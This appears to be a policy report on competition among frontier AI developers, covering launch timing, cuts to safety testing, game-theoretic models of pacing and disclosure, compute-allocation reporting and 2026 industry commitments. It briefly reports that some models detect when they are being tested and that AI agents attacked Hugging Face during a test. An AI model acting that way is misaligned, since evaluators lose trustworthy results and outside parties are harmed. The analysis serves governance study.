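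Launches by different companies also tend to fall close together. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) lists model launches by Anthropic on 1 September 2026, Google on 2 September and OpenAI on 3 September. Later that month, xAI and Anthropic launched models a day apart, and so did Anthropic and OpenAI. A frontier model takes more than a day to build, so at most these companies were choosing launch dates in response to each other. With so many launches in a month, some would fall close together by chance.

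### How much time do safety testers get?

Shorter safety tests are closer to the definition of racing, which includes taking less care. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*).

There were similar complaints a year earlier, in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. The Financial Times's sources were eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025)). They had reason to know, but their accounts can't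 show how testing time has changed on average across the industry.

Testers' problems also have other causes. The tests need increasing amounts of compute, and developers often make outside testers share limited access to a model, so a tester may run out of capacity as well as time. Some models can detect when they are being tested, which makes the results harder to trust however long the tests last. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that outside testers depend on developers' goodwill, because developers give them access voluntarily. Even a developer without rivals might give them little time, because nothing would oblige it to give more.

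Testing time could have fallen partly because newer models differ less from earlier ones. A model similar to one that testers have already studied may need less work than GPT-4 did. But a week of tests would still be too short if a small update added a dangerous ability.

Testing time before release may also be becoming a less useful measure. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a dangerous model could cause harm during training or internal tests, before any customer uses it. A developer could spend a month testing each model before launch and still be careless with the models it runs internally.

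### Prices and market shares

Price competition is easier to observe, but it isn't racing. In December 2025, running the same set of tests cost $1,201 on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, $1,294 on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and $1,498 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, according to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*. Prices this close could mean the companies were watching each other, or that their models cost similar amounts to serve. A price cut, such as OpenAI's 20% cut with GPT-6.2 Astra, could likewise come from pressure by rivals or from more efficient models.

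Anthropic earns a lot for each dollar it spends on serving paying customers, which also suggests that there is no price war, although it needs some of that money to pay for research. Developers therefore seem to compete less on price than on capability, and a low price is a poor guide to how fast a developer is trying to advance.

Economists often use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index to measure how concentrated a market is. The index is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and two companies with equal shares score 5,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of companies with equal shares that would have the same score. The table applies this method to figures from earlier sections.

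| Shares of | Companies counted | Index | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue, late 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | 5,000 | 2.0 |
| Compute, end of 2025 | The five labs Epoch AI covers | 2,300 | 4.3 |
| Days in the lead, February 2024 to June 2026 | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | 6,700 | 1.5 |

The revenue figure is too high because it leaves out Google and all other companies. Still, the industry can look like a near-monopoly or a contest between four or five companies, depending on what the shares measure. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) mentions figures that put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in coding tools for businesses, even though OpenAI had led the capability index for most of that year.

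It is also unclear how concentration affects racing, because Gan's and Armstrong's models differ on when an extra lab makes the others race harder. A fall in the index could therefore mean more racing or no change.

### Does one developer's move change another's?

A better test would be whether a lab changes its schedule or safety work because of something a rival did. An observer would also have to account for causes that affect every lab, such as a new generation of chips.

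Suppose Lab B usually takes 90 days between releases. Lab A then launches a surprisingly good model, and B's next release comes after 60 days. New chips arrived at about the same time, so an observer compares B with a lab that bought the chips but doesn't compete with A. That lab's interval fell from 90 days to 75. The chips therefore explain about 15 days of B's 30-day reduction, and A's launch may explain the other 15.

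Racing still might not explain those 15 days. B may have worked faster because A had shown that a method worked, as happened when several labs copied OpenAI's o1. Checking whether B shortened its safety tests would help to separate the two explanations, since learning a better method gives B no reason to shorten them.

*Silent Revision* (2026) compares successive versions of developers' safety policies, which is one possible way to measure safety effort. Meta, for example, used to promise not to release a model whose risk it rated as high, but later changed this to releasing such a model with protective measures. An observer could check whether these changes tend to follow rivals' launches. The observer would also have to account for new laws, because developers sometimes revise their policies to comply with them.

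Economists already use event studies, which look for changes just after an event, to measure how launches affect investors. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that shares that usually move with AI news did better than those that don't around the time of 29 frontier model launches. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) also uses launches to study investors' expectations. No similar study seems to exist of how launches affect rivals' release dates. It would be harder because share prices can react within minutes, while a lab may take months to respond and much else can happen in the meantime.

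Epoch AI's dates can be used to roughly measure the intensity of competition for OpenAI. Rivals took the lead from OpenAI four times between February 2024 and November 2025, and it regained the lead after 40, 84, 16 and 23 days. When it was already ahead, it took a median of about 56 days to beat its own record. OpenAI therefore seems to have hurried when it was behind.

But a rival usually overtakes OpenAI when OpenAI has already spent weeks or months on its next model. Measured from OpenAI's own previous record, the four intervals were 392, 122, 120 and 65 days, all longer than 56. These longer intervals don't show that losing the lead slowed OpenAI down either, because rivals are most likely to overtake it when its next model is late. An observer would need to know when OpenAI had originally planned each launch to tell whether it hurried.

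### What did the "code red" memos change?

Reports from inside companies sometimes reveal those plans. *OpenAI CEO declares “code red” as Gemini gains 200 million users* reports that after ChatGPT became popular in December 2022, Google's management declared a "code red" and Sundar Pichai moved teams across the company to work on competing products. Goldman (2025) reports that Pichai had warned that ChatGPT could threaten Google's search business. A rival's launch changed what Google's staff worked on, though this doesn't show that they took less care over safety.

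Three years later, the companies' positions had reversed. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and on 1 December Sam Altman declared a code red in a memo to OpenAI's staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and delayed projects such as advertising and AI agents. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo.

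The dispute is about whether the memo brought that launch forward. According to BGR's *ChatGPT's Big GPT-5.2 Upgrade Expected This Week*, The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned the launch for later in December but moved it up because of pressure from competitors. Some employees reportedly asked for more time to improve the model (*OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*).

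OpenAI denied that it was reacting to Google. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said the code red had helped with the release of GPT-5.2 but wasn't the reason for its timing. Executives also told Axios that OpenAI had worked on the model for many months and was developing several releases at once. Kahn points out that some customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have finished it before the memo.

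Both accounts could be largely true. A company can't build a model in response to last month's news, but it can launch a finished one sooner. If the original date was in late December, the launch moved by less than three weeks. That would be racing on a small scale, and the employees' request suggests that OpenAI gave up some improvements to the model by launching early. There is no direct evidence that it also gave up safety tests, and Simo said OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety procedures.

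The code red may even have slowed some frontier research. Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Altman told teams to pause work on AGI and on the video app Sora to concentrate on ChatGPT. If so, OpenAI responded to Google by moving people from long-term research to a product that was losing customers, and it would be wrong to treat the memo as proof of a race to AGI.

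OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told Bloomberg that the company had declared code reds several times before, whenever it wanted staff to concentrate on one thing, so the label alone is weak evidence of intense competition. The timing makes the evidence stronger, as does Altman's reported remark, "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen" (Fortune, 2025).

The table classifies each measure as a driver of racing, a signal of it, or neither.

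| Measure | Latest value | What else could produce it | Driver, signal or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at the top, per model | Median of about seven weeks, to June 2026 | Faster progress, or a company replacing its own models | Neither |
| Changes of the leading company | Nine from February 2024 to June 2026 | Recalculated scores, or a late release by the leader | Driver |
| Gap between the best two companies | About zero on Epoch AI's index in November 2026 | Copying, shared chips, or tests that are too easy | Driver |
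| Interval between advances on benchmarks | Median of 2.6 to 4.75 months, depending on the lab | Faster progress, or smaller steps | Neither |
| Time for safety testing | Days instead of weeks for some testers, July 2026 | Costly tests, limited access, or smaller steps | Signal, if the cut follows a rival's move |
| Price cuts | 20% for GPT-6.2 Astra | Cheaper inference, or ordinary competition | Neither |
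| Market concentration | Equivalent to about 2 equal companies by revenue, or 4.3 by compute | Different definitions of the market | Driver, but the direction is uncertain |
| "Code red" memos | OpenAI, December 2025 | A routine way to focus staff | Weak signal |
| Change in timing or safety effort after a rival's move | No reliable estimate | New chips, new laws, or learning from the rival | Strongest signal |

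## Does disclosure slow a race or speed it up?

Developers don't publish most of the evidence that could settle whether they are racing, such as their planned launch dates and how they divide research between capabilities and safety. Publishing it would inform regulators and the public, but also rivals, who might slow down, speed up or copy what they learn. Their reaction depends on whether a developer discloses its models' capabilities, its research findings, its use of compute or its safety practices.

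### Does it help to know how strong rivals are?

Armstrong and colleagues modelled a race in which each team chooses its safety level once, and concluded that information about capability makes that race more dangerous. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and with teams that know everyone's.

If nobody knows anything, all n teams choose the same safety level, s, and the most capable team wins. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount, δ. Its chance of winning rises by δ/µ, where µ is the maximum capability. Winning instead of losing is worth es to it, where e is enmity, because a loser gets (1 − e)s. The cut also costs the team δ whenever it would have won anyway, which happens 1/n of the time. The gain and the cost are equal when

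s = µ/(ne).

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, safety is 0.5 when the teams don't know where they stand, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If they know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety is its lead divided by e. The lead averages a third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67%. The risk is lower without this knowledge because cutting corners changes the result only if the rival is close. A team that doesn't know where it stands therefore gains little by cutting corners, while a leader that knows its rival is just behind has to do so to stay ahead.

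The table gives the average chance of disaster for two teams when e = 1, calculated from the model's assumptions.

| Maximum capability (µ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

In the first two rows, all the extra danger comes from teams learning their own capability. Real developers already know how good their own models are, so disclosure by their rivals would move them from the third column to the fourth. That raises the risk only in the last two rows, and it can lower the risk when there is less enmity. When e and µ are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they know everyone's. The case against disclosure in this model is therefore weaker than Armstrong and colleagues make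 it sound.

These averages also combine two opposite effects. With µ and e at 1, teams that learn each other's capabilities are safer than teams that don't if the lead is above 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time, and less safe otherwise. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds both effects in its study of how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety. Rivals that discover they are far apart can be more careful, while rivals that discover they are close have more reason to cut corners. A regulator couldn't avoid the harmful effect by announcing only the large gaps, because everyone would then infer from its silence that the gap was small.

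Knowing who is ahead may also make it easier to share the prize. Bova and colleagues extended Armstrong's model by letting firms pledge to donate part of the winner's profits. They compared pledges made before firms learn each other's capabilities with pledges made after. Firms that pledged before rarely wanted to back out once they learned the capabilities, and firms would often accept a wider range of pledges after learning them.

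Developers can already test each other's public models, and they know that the best few are close in capability. New capability disclosures would therefore mostly be about unreleased models.

### Can hidden progress undermine pacing?

In the two-firm model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm advances at the same speed as the safety threshold because its rival would notice and respond if it went faster. Fudenberg and Koh also study a version with a deployment lag, L, in which a firm's new capability earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only after L years.

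A firm that secretly goes at full speed has L years before its rival can react. In the earlier example, the threshold moves at half of full speed, so a two-year lag puts the firm one year of full-speed work ahead. Once the rival notices, it goes at full speed too but can't close the gap. The cheating firm keeps about 3% more profit for each year of lag, until a disaster ends both firms' profits.

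Suppose the hazard is 0.03 a year and the other numbers are as before. Pacing is worth 33 times a firm's current annual profit. Cheating is worth

100 − 75e^(−0.01L),

where e is the base of natural logarithms, not enmity. With no lag, this is 25, so cheating doesn't pay. With a lag of 12 years, it is slightly above 33, and pacing breaks down. If the rival never noticed, cheating would be worth 100.

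Twelve years is far longer than any developer hides a model, but the firms in the example also grow slowly. The table's last column multiplies the growth, discount and hazard rates by ten, so a firm's own progress at full speed multiplies its profits by 2.7 in a year.

| Hazard per year in the original example | Longest lag that allows pacing | Longest lag if everything happens ten times as fast |
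|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | None | None |
| 0.021 | 1.1 years | 1.3 months |
| 0.025 | 5.6 years | 6.8 months |
| 0.03 | 11.8 years | 14 months |
| 0.05 or more | Any | Any |

The faster version better resembles AI companies, whose revenues can multiply in a year. ChinaTalk estimates that American labs are about two months ahead of their public releases. In the faster version, that lag would be a problem for pacing only if the danger were barely large enough to justify pacing at all. A lag of half a year would be a problem over a wider range of danger levels.

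Disclosure affects whether firms can pace only when the hazard is intermediate. In the original example, firms won't pace if the hazard is below 0.02, even if they see everything immediately, because both prefer to race. If it is 0.05 or more, they can pace without seeing anything. In between, openness makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, since racing is an equilibrium however short the disclosure lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company, such as staff from METR, could shorten the lag by tracking models before release. But the evaluators would have to tell rivals enough to reassure them, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment suggest that a company may not allow this.

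The model also assumes that a hidden capability is harmless until deployment. If an AI system could cause a disaster during internal use, as Marius Hobbhahn warns, cheating would be less attractive, because the firm would face the danger before it earned anything. Cheating would also be worse for everyone else, because they would be exposed to a danger they couldn't see.

The two models reach different conclusions about information mainly because rivals can respond to each other's choices in only one of them. Armstrong's teams learn something and then choose once. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* hold back only because a rival can respond if they speed up. If they also had to choose one speed forever, each would compare a payoff of 100 for speeding with 33 for pacing, and knowing the other's speed wouldn't stop either of them from speeding.

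Armstrong's teams learn who is stronger, while these firms learn whether the other has sped up. Rivals can learn mostly who is ahead from a single test score, so disclosing one may provoke a close follower or a nervous leader. Regular reports over several months would also show how fast each is moving, which rivals need to know to hold each other to a pace.

### What if a firm can't restart?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines what happens when companies can't be sure that their competitors will stop. In its model, two firms develop at the same speed until each decides to stop, and stopping is permanent. Disaster can happen only while at least one firm is still developing.

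If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would stop if its rival had already stopped. A firm at that point can stop first because it knows the other will follow. If news of a stop takes time to arrive, the first firm to stop loses ground and remains exposed to the risks of its rival's work until the rival finds out.

In the paper's numerical example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5 a year, its rival's progress lowers them at 0.25, the discount rate is 0.1, and the hazard is 1 while either firm continues. (The paper doesn't specify the unit of time, so this report uses years for convenience.) The table shows the value of each course of action, as a multiple of current annual profit, if the rival stops as soon as it notices that the firm has stopped.

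| Average time to notice a stop | Both race forever | Stop first | Wait for the rival to stop, then follow | Both stop at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 1 year | 1.2 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 5 weeks | 1.2 | 8.9 | 9.5 | 10 |

When news that a rival has stopped takes 20 years to arrive, stopping first is worse than racing forever, so two firms can race until disaster even though stopping together would be worth over eight times as much. In this example, if the news takes less than 15 years, both firms eventually stop, but each would still rather stop second, so they may delay while each waits for the other. Fudenberg and Koh show that, once monitoring is fast enough, the expected delay shrinks roughly in proportion to the time it takes to notice a stop.

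All of this assumes that each firm trusts the other to behave rationally. Fudenberg and Koh then allow for the possibility that a rival would not stop under any circumstances. In that case, faster news reduces what a firm loses by stopping first, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof, which tempts firms to wait when they might otherwise have stopped together on an agreed date.

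Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that the other is rational. With the same numbers, the effect of faster news is as follows:

- If a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to notice on average, rational firms can agree to stop at once, though they may also race forever.
- Between about seven months and 2.3 years, waiting for proof is so tempting that the agreement fails, and every equilibrium ends in disaster.
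- Below about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and rational firms may stop again.

Where trust is very low, a small improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm, and it would take a large improvement to undo that harm. The example is extreme, since the hazard alone implies a 63% chance of disaster within a year. More generally, companies that don't trust each other may use better information as a reason to wait.

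AI developers can also restart research by moving chips back from customers, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes them better. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if firms could resume, the threat of doing so might help firms stop earlier, but might also prolong a race.

### Should developers publish their research?

Nick Bostrom, who worked on Armstrong's model, considered more kinds of disclosure in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought openness about safety methods and goals was probably good, but warned that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make the race closer just as advanced AI arrived. A developer with a year's lead can use some of that time for precautions. If publication lets its rivals catch up to within a month, the developer could lose its lead by taking any precaution that delays it by more than a month.

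Armstrong's formula gives the same result. A leader with a lead of 0.2 and an e of 0.5 has a safety of 0.4. If publication halves its lead, its safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%.

Gan reaches the opposite conclusion for fuller openness. In this version of the three-lab model, all the labs publish every capability finding at once and build on a shared frontier. No lab can get ahead, so being faster doesn't improve its chance of winning the prize, and the contest disappears.

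Sharing the frontier also removes the hazard externality. A racing lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. With a shared frontier, finishing a month sooner exposes the lab to all of the added danger and gains it only 0.25% from discounting. All three labs face the same danger and gain, so they all want the speed a common rule would set. They would put an average of 0.06% of their compute into capability research, compared with 50% when racing.

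Bostrom's warning and Gan's result rest on different assumptions about what happens after publication. Bostrom's warning applies if labs share their current methods but keep later ones secret, because they then start level and can still compete for a lead. In Gan's model, a lab can never gain a lead from a discovery, however fast it works.

Gan acknowledges that real releases fall short of this in three ways: they come late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever the labs publish. In the model, each month of head start raises a lab's odds against a given rival by about 8%, so a lab that published three months late would still have a 25% advantage. Labs would also have reason to move their most valuable work into private projects. The result determines only the labs' average contribution, not how much each one contributes. The model also leaves out the expense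 of capability research and counts only its effect on the shared path. Real companies would have to pay for research that they gave away, and might leave the work to others.

The industry's history looks more like Bostrom's case than Gan's. Followers learned enough from Google's transformer and OpenAI's o1 to catch up, and everyone still had a chance to get ahead next time, so leaders have a reason to publish less. A company could give less away by disclosing a model's capabilities but not its methods for building it, though OpenAI's launch of o1 suggests that even results alone can help competitors.

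Safety findings are different because they make everyone's models less dangerous, but they can still make labs hurry. Gan's model doesn't include the sharing of safety findings, but it can show the effect of making safety research 25% more productive, which sharing might achieve. If the labs kept their research shares at 50%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead they raise their shares to 61%, because each month of haste is now less dangerous, and the risk falls only to 66%. The labs lose about a quarter of the safety benefit this way, but the risk is still lower than before.

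### Could developers publish how they use their compute?

Dean and Larsen propose that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute, but not what they discover with it. Their scheme, Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, has four steps.

1. **Logging.** The company records every job that runs on its chips, including who started it, how long it ran and on which type of chip. For most jobs it also records which data they used, and for jobs that run a model, whether the output feeds into training.
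2. **Classification.** The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit and estimates how many chips sat idle. AI systems and people then decide which jobs count as capability research, under the strict definition that includes safety work if it also improves capabilities.
3. **Publication.** The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, together with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.
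4. **Audit.** An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

The company would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as something other than capability research. Larger projects would be more likely to be sampled. A project that used a tenth of the compute in that category would have about a 96% chance of being sampled, so readers could judge whether the company had classed its biggest projects correctly.

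Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two invented disclosures. They aren't data from any company.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Automated checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

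Rivals that see only a lab's chip order can easily overestimate its research effort, because most of the chips may be for customers. If the lab published how it splits its compute between research and customers, these rivals would have less reason to speed up. Publishing the split could also speed up a race, because a rival that had underestimated the lab's research might decide to do more of its own.

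Gan's model suggests that publication wouldn't slow labs that already had accurate beliefs. In its equilibrium, every lab correctly expects the others to put 50% of their compute into capability research, and they race anyway. Publishing the figure wouldn't change the prize or make a lab take more of the danger into account. Disclosure would be more useful if the labs wanted to pace but each feared that the others would cheat. Dean and Larsen hope that disclosure could let competitors trust a company that says it is pacing, and they argue that this could lead to a "race to the top".

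A report every two weeks would also reveal a lab's change of speed sooner than a new model would. Labs move chips to research before the research produces results, so rivals could respond before the faster lab had built much of a lead. The lag that *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes might fall from months to weeks.

A company that has promised to slow down has a reason to understate its capability research. Dean and Larsen don't think the basic scheme could withstand that incentive, but they estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If this means six percentage points of all compute, a lab that reported using 20% for capability research might really be using 26%. If progress grows as the square root of research compute, as in Gan's model, the lab would advance about 14% faster than it claimed and gain less than two months on an honest rival in a year. Rivals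 could easily tell a lab using 20% from one using 66%, but they couldn't rule out a small amount of cheating.

Nobody has tested the estimate on a working company, and Dean and Larsen say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail. They also think the penalty for misreporting matters. They suggest that companies first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California already requires, and later make them in financial reports or under a new legal duty with stronger penalties.

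### What do current laws make developers disclose?

Three laws require the largest developers to disclose some of their safety practices. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with extra duties for the most powerful ones.

| Law | What the public can see | What only regulators see |
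|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A safety framework, changes to it, and a report with each new frontier model that summarises its risk assessments | Serious incidents, and regular summaries of the risks from models the company uses internally |
| RAISE Act | A safety framework | Safety incidents, within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | A summary of the content used for training | On request, a model's training compute, training time and test results; also serious incidents and notice of very large training runs |

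None of these laws requires a developer to publish how it divides its compute or how fast its unreleased models are improving. California's model reports come out with the model, when rivals can test it themselves. The summaries of internal risks that California requires might reveal hidden progress earlier, but they go to a state office, not to competitors.

The European rules come closest to covering compute. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold for extra duties, normally 10^25 operations. Regulators can therefore learn of a large training run before it ends. However, the documentation covers the compute used to train a particular model, so regulators learn little from it about how much a company spends on experiments. Final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024.

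Rules written for investors have revealed more about allocation, through Anthropic's stock market filing, though even that doesn't separate capability research from safety research.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The voluntary accord adds internal controls and outside audits, but Gan notes that it doesn't require the companies to publish the audit results. It therefore gives rivals no new way to check how fast the others are progressing.

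Publishing safety practices could still affect how careful developers are. California's law requires a large developer to publish and justify important changes to its framework within 30 days. If a company weakened a promise just after a rival's launch, outsiders could see both dates. That would be better evidence of racing than most current measures, although the company might have had another reason for the change.

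If a developer disclosed weak safety practices, its rivals might copy them. Domingos and Han found some sign of such copying in their experiment, but every participant could see the other side's choices, so the experiment can't show whether participants would have acted more safely if those choices had been hidden. A law that required both disclosure and a minimum safety standard would limit how far such copying could lower safety.

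Development might not slow down even if disclosure made every developer do more safety work. In Gan's model, when every lab raises its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, racing labs also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving no compute for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share, a common rule on research would lower that chance to 4%. Labs in the model have no reason to keep serving customers, so the model probably exaggerates how much they would speed up.

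The table brings together the likely effect of each kind of disclosure.

| What developers disclose | Likely effect on racing | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Capability levels, once | Slower or faster | Slower if rivals learn that they are far apart, faster if they learn that they are close |
| Unreleased capabilities, regularly | Slower | Rivals can respond, and the danger is great enough to justify pacing together but not alone |
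| That a developer has permanently stopped | Usually slower | Rivals trust each other, or the news arrives very quickly |
| All capability findings, immediately | Much slower | Every developer takes part, and none keeps research private |
| Some capability findings, or findings published late | Probably faster | Followers catch up, while leaders can still gain from their next discovery |
| Safety findings | Slightly faster, but less dangerous | The findings reduce danger by more than the extra speed adds |
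| Compute allocation | Slower, if it has any effect | Rivals had overestimated each other, or want to pace and can trust the audit |
| Safety practices, under current laws | Little direct effect | The laws reveal neither speed nor allocation to rivals |

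## Can commitments and norms of conduct hold rivals back?

No law yet limits how fast a developer may work, so restraint depends on what companies promise and what they expect of each other. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield studied when rivals can cooperate on safety in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argue that cooperation is easier under five conditions:

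- Each developer trusts the others to cooperate.
- All of them gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A developer that cooperates alone loses little (low exposure).
- A developer that defects while the others cooperate gains little (low advantage).
- All of them do badly if nobody cooperates.

The short race in Han's model shows how much trust each condition can replace. At a 70% risk of a setback, two safe developers earn 50 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 22.5. An unsafe developer earns 45 against a safe rival, which earns nothing. If p is the probability that the rival is safe, being safe pays when

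50p > 45p + 22.5(1 − p),

which means that p is above 0.82. The table changes one payoff at a time.

| Change | Trust needed |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Two safe developers earn 60 each instead of 50 | 60% |
| A safe developer with an unsafe rival earns 15 instead of 0 | 60% |
| An unsafe developer with a safe rival earns 30 instead of 45 | 53% |
| Two unsafe developers earn 10 each instead of 22.5 | 67% |

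A developer that is 75% sure its rival will be safe would cut corners in the first row and be safe in all the others. So companies that can't win their rivals' trust could still cooperate if they changed what each stands to lose. Askell and colleagues suggest correcting false beliefs about races, doing research together, allowing more outside oversight and rewarding good conduct.

### Pledges with a penalty

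Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) added promises to the race model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Developers can choose whether to sign a safety pledge, and only those that sign and then break it face a penalty. The researchers find that this leads to good outcomes throughout the short race, whereas punishing all unsafe developers can do harm when the risk is low. They judge outcomes mainly by what the developers earn, as in Han's earlier model, and leave out harm to bystanders.

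Suppose that the risk of a setback is 60%, so that breaking a promise to a safe rival earns 60 per round instead of 50. Suppose also that signing commits a developer to being safe only if its rival signs too. Two signers who keep their promise earn 50 each, but if either developer refuses to sign, both are unsafe and earn 30 each. A developer therefore loses nothing by signing, even if its rival refuses. Without a penalty, each signer would earn more by cheating, but any penalty above 10 per round makes it worthwhile to keep the promise.

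A penalty for breaking a commitment works only if someone can detect the breach and impose the penalty. In 2026, AI developers' promises about speed carried no penalty except damage to a company's reputation.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Anthropic used to promise in the policy that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

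Anthropic's remaining promise applies mostly when the company has a significant lead, and such leads are now rare. That is also when Anthropic would need the promise least, because in Armstrong's model a leader that is far enough ahead chooses to be careful without one.

The requirements in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company revised in April 2025, also depend on what rivals do. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also check that the change did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

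In June 2026, OpenAI still called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, it announced a rewrite of the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It was still applying the framework's thresholds in September.

Both companies' conditions can be read as realistic. A developer that keeps expensive safeguards while a careless rival takes its customers may lose its influence without making the world safer. The threat to respond can also restrain rivals, as it does in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, because a rival has less to gain from relaxing its safeguards if it knows OpenAI might then do the same.

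Such conditions can also be read as weakening safety standards. If every developer had OpenAI's clause, one careless release would allow all the others to lower their safeguards to just above the careless company's level. Fortune reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it.

OpenAI's test of overall risk may not prevent this. If criminals need only one dangerous model, a second adds little risk, so the test is easiest to pass when a rival has already done the most damage. The test is stricter for accidents that each model could cause by itself. If two models each have an independent 10% risk of causing a disaster, their combined risk is 19%, nearly double the risk from one.

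OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment is a useful protection because outsiders could then see whether a rival's conduct was the reason. However, the framework may not bind the company tightly. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical analysis of the 2025 version, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it specifies so little about how much assurance safeguards must provide.

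### What did developers do in 2026?

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to the AI Futures Project, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Their statement is better evidence of racing than complaints about speed alone, because it implies that companies would go slower without that pressure. But the signatories don't necessarily decide how fast their companies go.

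OpenAI slowed some of its work in August, before any of its competitors had agreed to do the same. It paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and put its largest planned such run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: its AI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, and its upcoming model Astra might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards.

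On 12 September, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he cited the Hugging Face attack and the growing use of AI to build better AI, and proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
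3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to taking only the first step unilaterally. Sam Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would also admit such evaluators, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). Business Standard reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", while Demis Hassabis linked the essay to his own proposal for a body that would test models and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. None of these replies included a speed or a date.

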